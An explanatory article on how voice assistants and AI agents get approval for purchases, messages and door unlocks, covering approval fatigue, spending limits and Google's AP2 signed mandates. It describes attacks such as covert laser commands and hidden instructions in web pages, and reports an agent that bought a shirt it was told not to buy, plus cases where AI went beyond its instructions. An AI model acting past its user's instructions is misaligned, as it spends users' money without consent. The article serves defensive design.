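Siri will unlock a door only from an unlocked device, but users can ask it to lock one even when they are away from home. eufy's *Apple Home Feature Guide* says the company's locks cannot be unlocked by voice through a HomePod. Apple's rule and the Gemini app's handover both make approval depend on something other than voice, whereas Alexa relies on a spoken PIN.

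Amazon is much less strict about purchases, which need no code by default. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Buy [item] now" and "Check out my cart" as requests Alexa accepts. Owners can set a code or turn voice purchasing off. The account holder must, by default, approve each purchase from Amazon made through an add-on for children.

These settings may not apply when a user has given payment details directly to an add-on's developer. If Alexa+ books a table or a ride through an outside company, that company emails a confirmation afterwards, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. Because the email arrives after the booking, the user cannot use it to approve the booking first. Purchase settings are becoming more important as people buy more by voice. Amazon says customers complete three times as many purchases through Alexa+ as through the original Alexa, according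 to Modern Retail (2026).

Google's feature list for Gemini for Home includes shopping lists but not purchases, and does not specify when the assistant asks before sending a message. Siri has traditionally read each message back and asked whether to send it. According to MacRumors' *iOS 16*, users have been able to turn the question off since that 2022 release, because it can be a nuisance in a long conversation. Apple (2026) has since given Siri more actions across apps, so the company has to choose between speed and a confirmation in more places.

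### How often people approve without reading

The best recent figures on confirmations come from programmers rather than users of voice assistants. Claude Code, an AI tool from Anthropic that writes and runs software, was designed to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Early in 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

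A high approval rate does not prove people are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. So Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

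Anthropic published these results to support replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and people might be more careful about their own front door. But low stakes do not explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

People sometimes refuse when an assistant asks for approval. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Most participants in the 2025 experiment by Leschanowsky and colleagues declined a moderately intrusive spoken request when both answers were read at normal speed. Both cases involved an occasional question with a real choice, which suggests that assistants should ask for confirmation only when an action matters. A household that gives 20 commands a day would face 600 confirmations a month if the assistant asked about every command. It would face 34 if the assistant asked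 only about one door opening a day and four purchases a month.

Too many confirmation requests also lead people to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands.

#### Could software do the approving?

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It compares each action with what the user asked for, and it ignores web pages and files, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A similar check could help a voice assistant resist a malicious message or calendar invitation.

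The check would do much less against a command sent by laser. A covert voice command reaches the software as the user's own request, so opening the door would appear to be what the user wanted. The check also has trouble judging how far permission extends. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the AI had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17%, mostly because it treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered.

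### Limits on spending and actions

A limit reduces the damage even if nobody notices the command and the software thinks it is genuine. For purchases, the limit has to cover a period as well as a single order. An assistant that can spend up to $50 at a time could still place ten orders and spend $500. With a daily limit,

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices.

An owner who sets a limit of $50 a day and checks the account once a week could lose up to $350.

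Goodwin advises companies to define the type of purchase, the amount, the permitted sellers and the timing, and to pause for approval when a seller or amount is unusual. If a user withdraws permission, the change should take effect before the next transaction. The US rule on correcting errors gives companies a legal reason to add such steps. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size among the safeguards already in use.

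Amazon already offers one kind of limited standing permission. Its Auto-Buy feature buys a product when the price falls to a target, while Scheduled Actions can put items in a cart for the customer to review, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). The target price limits what the customer pays but does not show who set it, so creating an Auto-Buy order deserves at least as much protection as buying the product immediately.

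### Signed authorization records

A retailer that receives an order from an AI agent cannot see what the user allowed the agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the retailer a record it can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

If the user is present and wants to buy $200 headphones, the purchase works like this:

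1. The agent chooses the headphones, and the retailer sends it a signed description of the order.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the retailer and a Payment Mandate for the payment companies. Both are tied to the order by a hash, a short code calculated from the retailer's description that changes if the order does.
3. A "trusted surface", such as an approval screen, shows the user the order and obtains their signed approval. It must run on conventional code, not a language model, so hidden instructions cannot persuade it to misreport the order.
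4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
5. The retailer checks the signature on the Checkout Mandate and makes sure the hash matches the order it created. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.
6. The retailer and the processor send back receipts for the order and the payment.

If the user will be away, they approve limits instead, such as a specific model of headphones for no more than $200. The approved limits include the agent's cryptographic key so that another agent cannot use them. They should expire as soon as practical. The agent later signs the order itself, and the retailer checks the order against every limit that applies to it. The agent cannot use the same limits for another order unless the previous one was rejected.

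#### The gap between the records

An August Fortune article, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

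This can happen because the user may have given the agent access to the account weeks earlier. The retailer sees that the access is still valid, but the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. Luitel proposes that every company involved should record the same short-lived reference number for the task, and that the retailer should check the task's limits before accepting an order. The provider would also keep the user's original request, so investigators could compare it with the limits.

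In Luitel's view, AP2 meets some of these needs but does not specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. According to AP2, its specification leaves out retention and retrieval. The US standards agency NIST is working on ways for agents to prove their authority, but its proposed first project covers agents inside organizations, not a shopper's agent dealing with several companies.

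#### If the voice instruction was false

AP2 does not specify how an agent works out what the user wants, so its records begin after the assistant has interpreted the voice command. Suppose a covert command tells an assistant to buy headphones. If the user has to approve the order on their phone, they can refuse it and stop the purchase. The separate approval provides this protection, and the signature only preserves proof of that approval.

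If the approval screen also accepted a spoken "yes", the attacker could supply it. The retailer would receive a valid record because every company had followed the rules. The retailer could also receive a valid record if an attack changed a spoken limit from $20 to $200 and the user approved the result without reading it.

AP2 also lets a retailer accept a signature because it trusts the agent's provider, even if the user has no cryptographic key. In that case, the record is only as reliable as the provider's method of obtaining approval. Keeping the original request, as Luitel suggests, would help if the software had misinterpreted the user, but not if the request came from a laser, because the provider would have saved the attacker's words as the user's. A signed record could make it harder for the user to dispute an order they didn't place.

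### Drivers and people who rely on voice

Approving a request on a phone takes most people a few seconds, but someone who cannot use their hands may have to wait for another person to help. Drivers should not be reading an order or looking for a phone while the car is moving. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry*, the HomePod owner who complained about having to unlock an iPhone to open the garage also asked about "dummy switches" and automations that would get round the rule. This is only one person's complaint, but people may end up less secure if they find a way to avoid a safeguard they cannot use comfortably.

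The approval has to come through a channel the attacker does not control, but the user doesn't have to touch a phone. Google's rules let a device maker skip the PIN when a key fob is near the door. This would suit a driver arriving home with the fob in a pocket, but would work less well at night, because a fob hanging in the hall would also be near the door. The lock could instead require the fob to have arrived within the past few minutes.

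For someone who relies entirely on speech, an assistant could play a new four-digit code through an earphone or hearing aid and ask the user to repeat it. An attacker who cannot hear the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Because the code changes each time, anyone who overhears it cannot use it later, as they could with a fixed PIN. A deaf user could read the code on a watch or phone. Other users might prefer a large button or a wheelchair switch, and they should be able to choose the method during setup.

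### Safeguards for four actions

How much protection an action needs depends on the harm it could do and whether anyone could reverse that harm in time:

lasting harm = initial harm × chance that nobody can undo it in time

A spending limit based only on price would treat very different purchases alike. Suppose an attacker orders $200 headphones to the owner's home, and there is a 10% chance that the owner will miss the return deadline. The expected lasting harm is $20. If the attacker instead orders an emailed $200 gift card and has a 95% chance of spending it before anyone can cancel it, the expected lasting harm is $190. These percentages are invented for illustration.

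The table applies this reasoning to four actions.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the user undo it? | Before the action | Limits | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music | Annoyance or lost sleep | Yes, by stopping it | No confirmation | Lower maximum volume at night | A stop button and a spoken stop command |
| Sending a message | Embarrassment, fraud or a leaked secret | Not once someone has read it | Read back the recipient and text, with separate approval for new contacts or sensitive information | Only known contacts by voice alone | A copy on the user's phone |
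| Buying a $200 item | Up to $200, plus the trouble of returning it | Usually, if the user notices and the seller accepts returns | Separate approval showing the item, price, seller and address | A weekly budget and a list of approved addresses | A receipt and an hour to cancel before the order goes to the seller |
| Opening the front door | Theft or injury | The user can lock the door again, but someone may already be inside | Separate approval from an authorized person | One door, which locks again automatically | An immediate alert to every adult in the home |

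Here "separate approval" means a fingerprint, face scan or passcode on another device, or an equivalent such as the one-time code. If nobody responds, the assistant should do nothing. People inside must always be able to open the door by hand, so that a failed approval cannot trap them in a fire.

Messages are the hardest of the four to get right. People send them often, so approving each one separately would be tiring and make the feature much less useful to drivers. Reading the message back catches mistakes without anyone having to look at a screen, but an attacker could still supply the "yes". A ten-second delay before sending would give anyone who hears the message a chance to cancel it. The stricter rule for new contacts and sensitive information covers the messages most likely to help a thief, such as one that forwards a passcode to a stranger.

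For the $200 item, the hour's delay gives the owner time to stop the purchase instead of reversing it later. The delay would not help an owner who is asleep, so the order also needs approval beforehand. Gift cards and new delivery addresses should need approval whatever the price. A household could let the assistant reorder familiar groceries within the weekly budget without asking.

The settings need as much protection as the actions they control. If a spoken command could raise the budget, approve a new address or turn off phone approval, an attacker would send that command first. Turning down the volume can also silence the replies that would reveal an attack, so security alerts should have their own minimum volume and also go to a phone.
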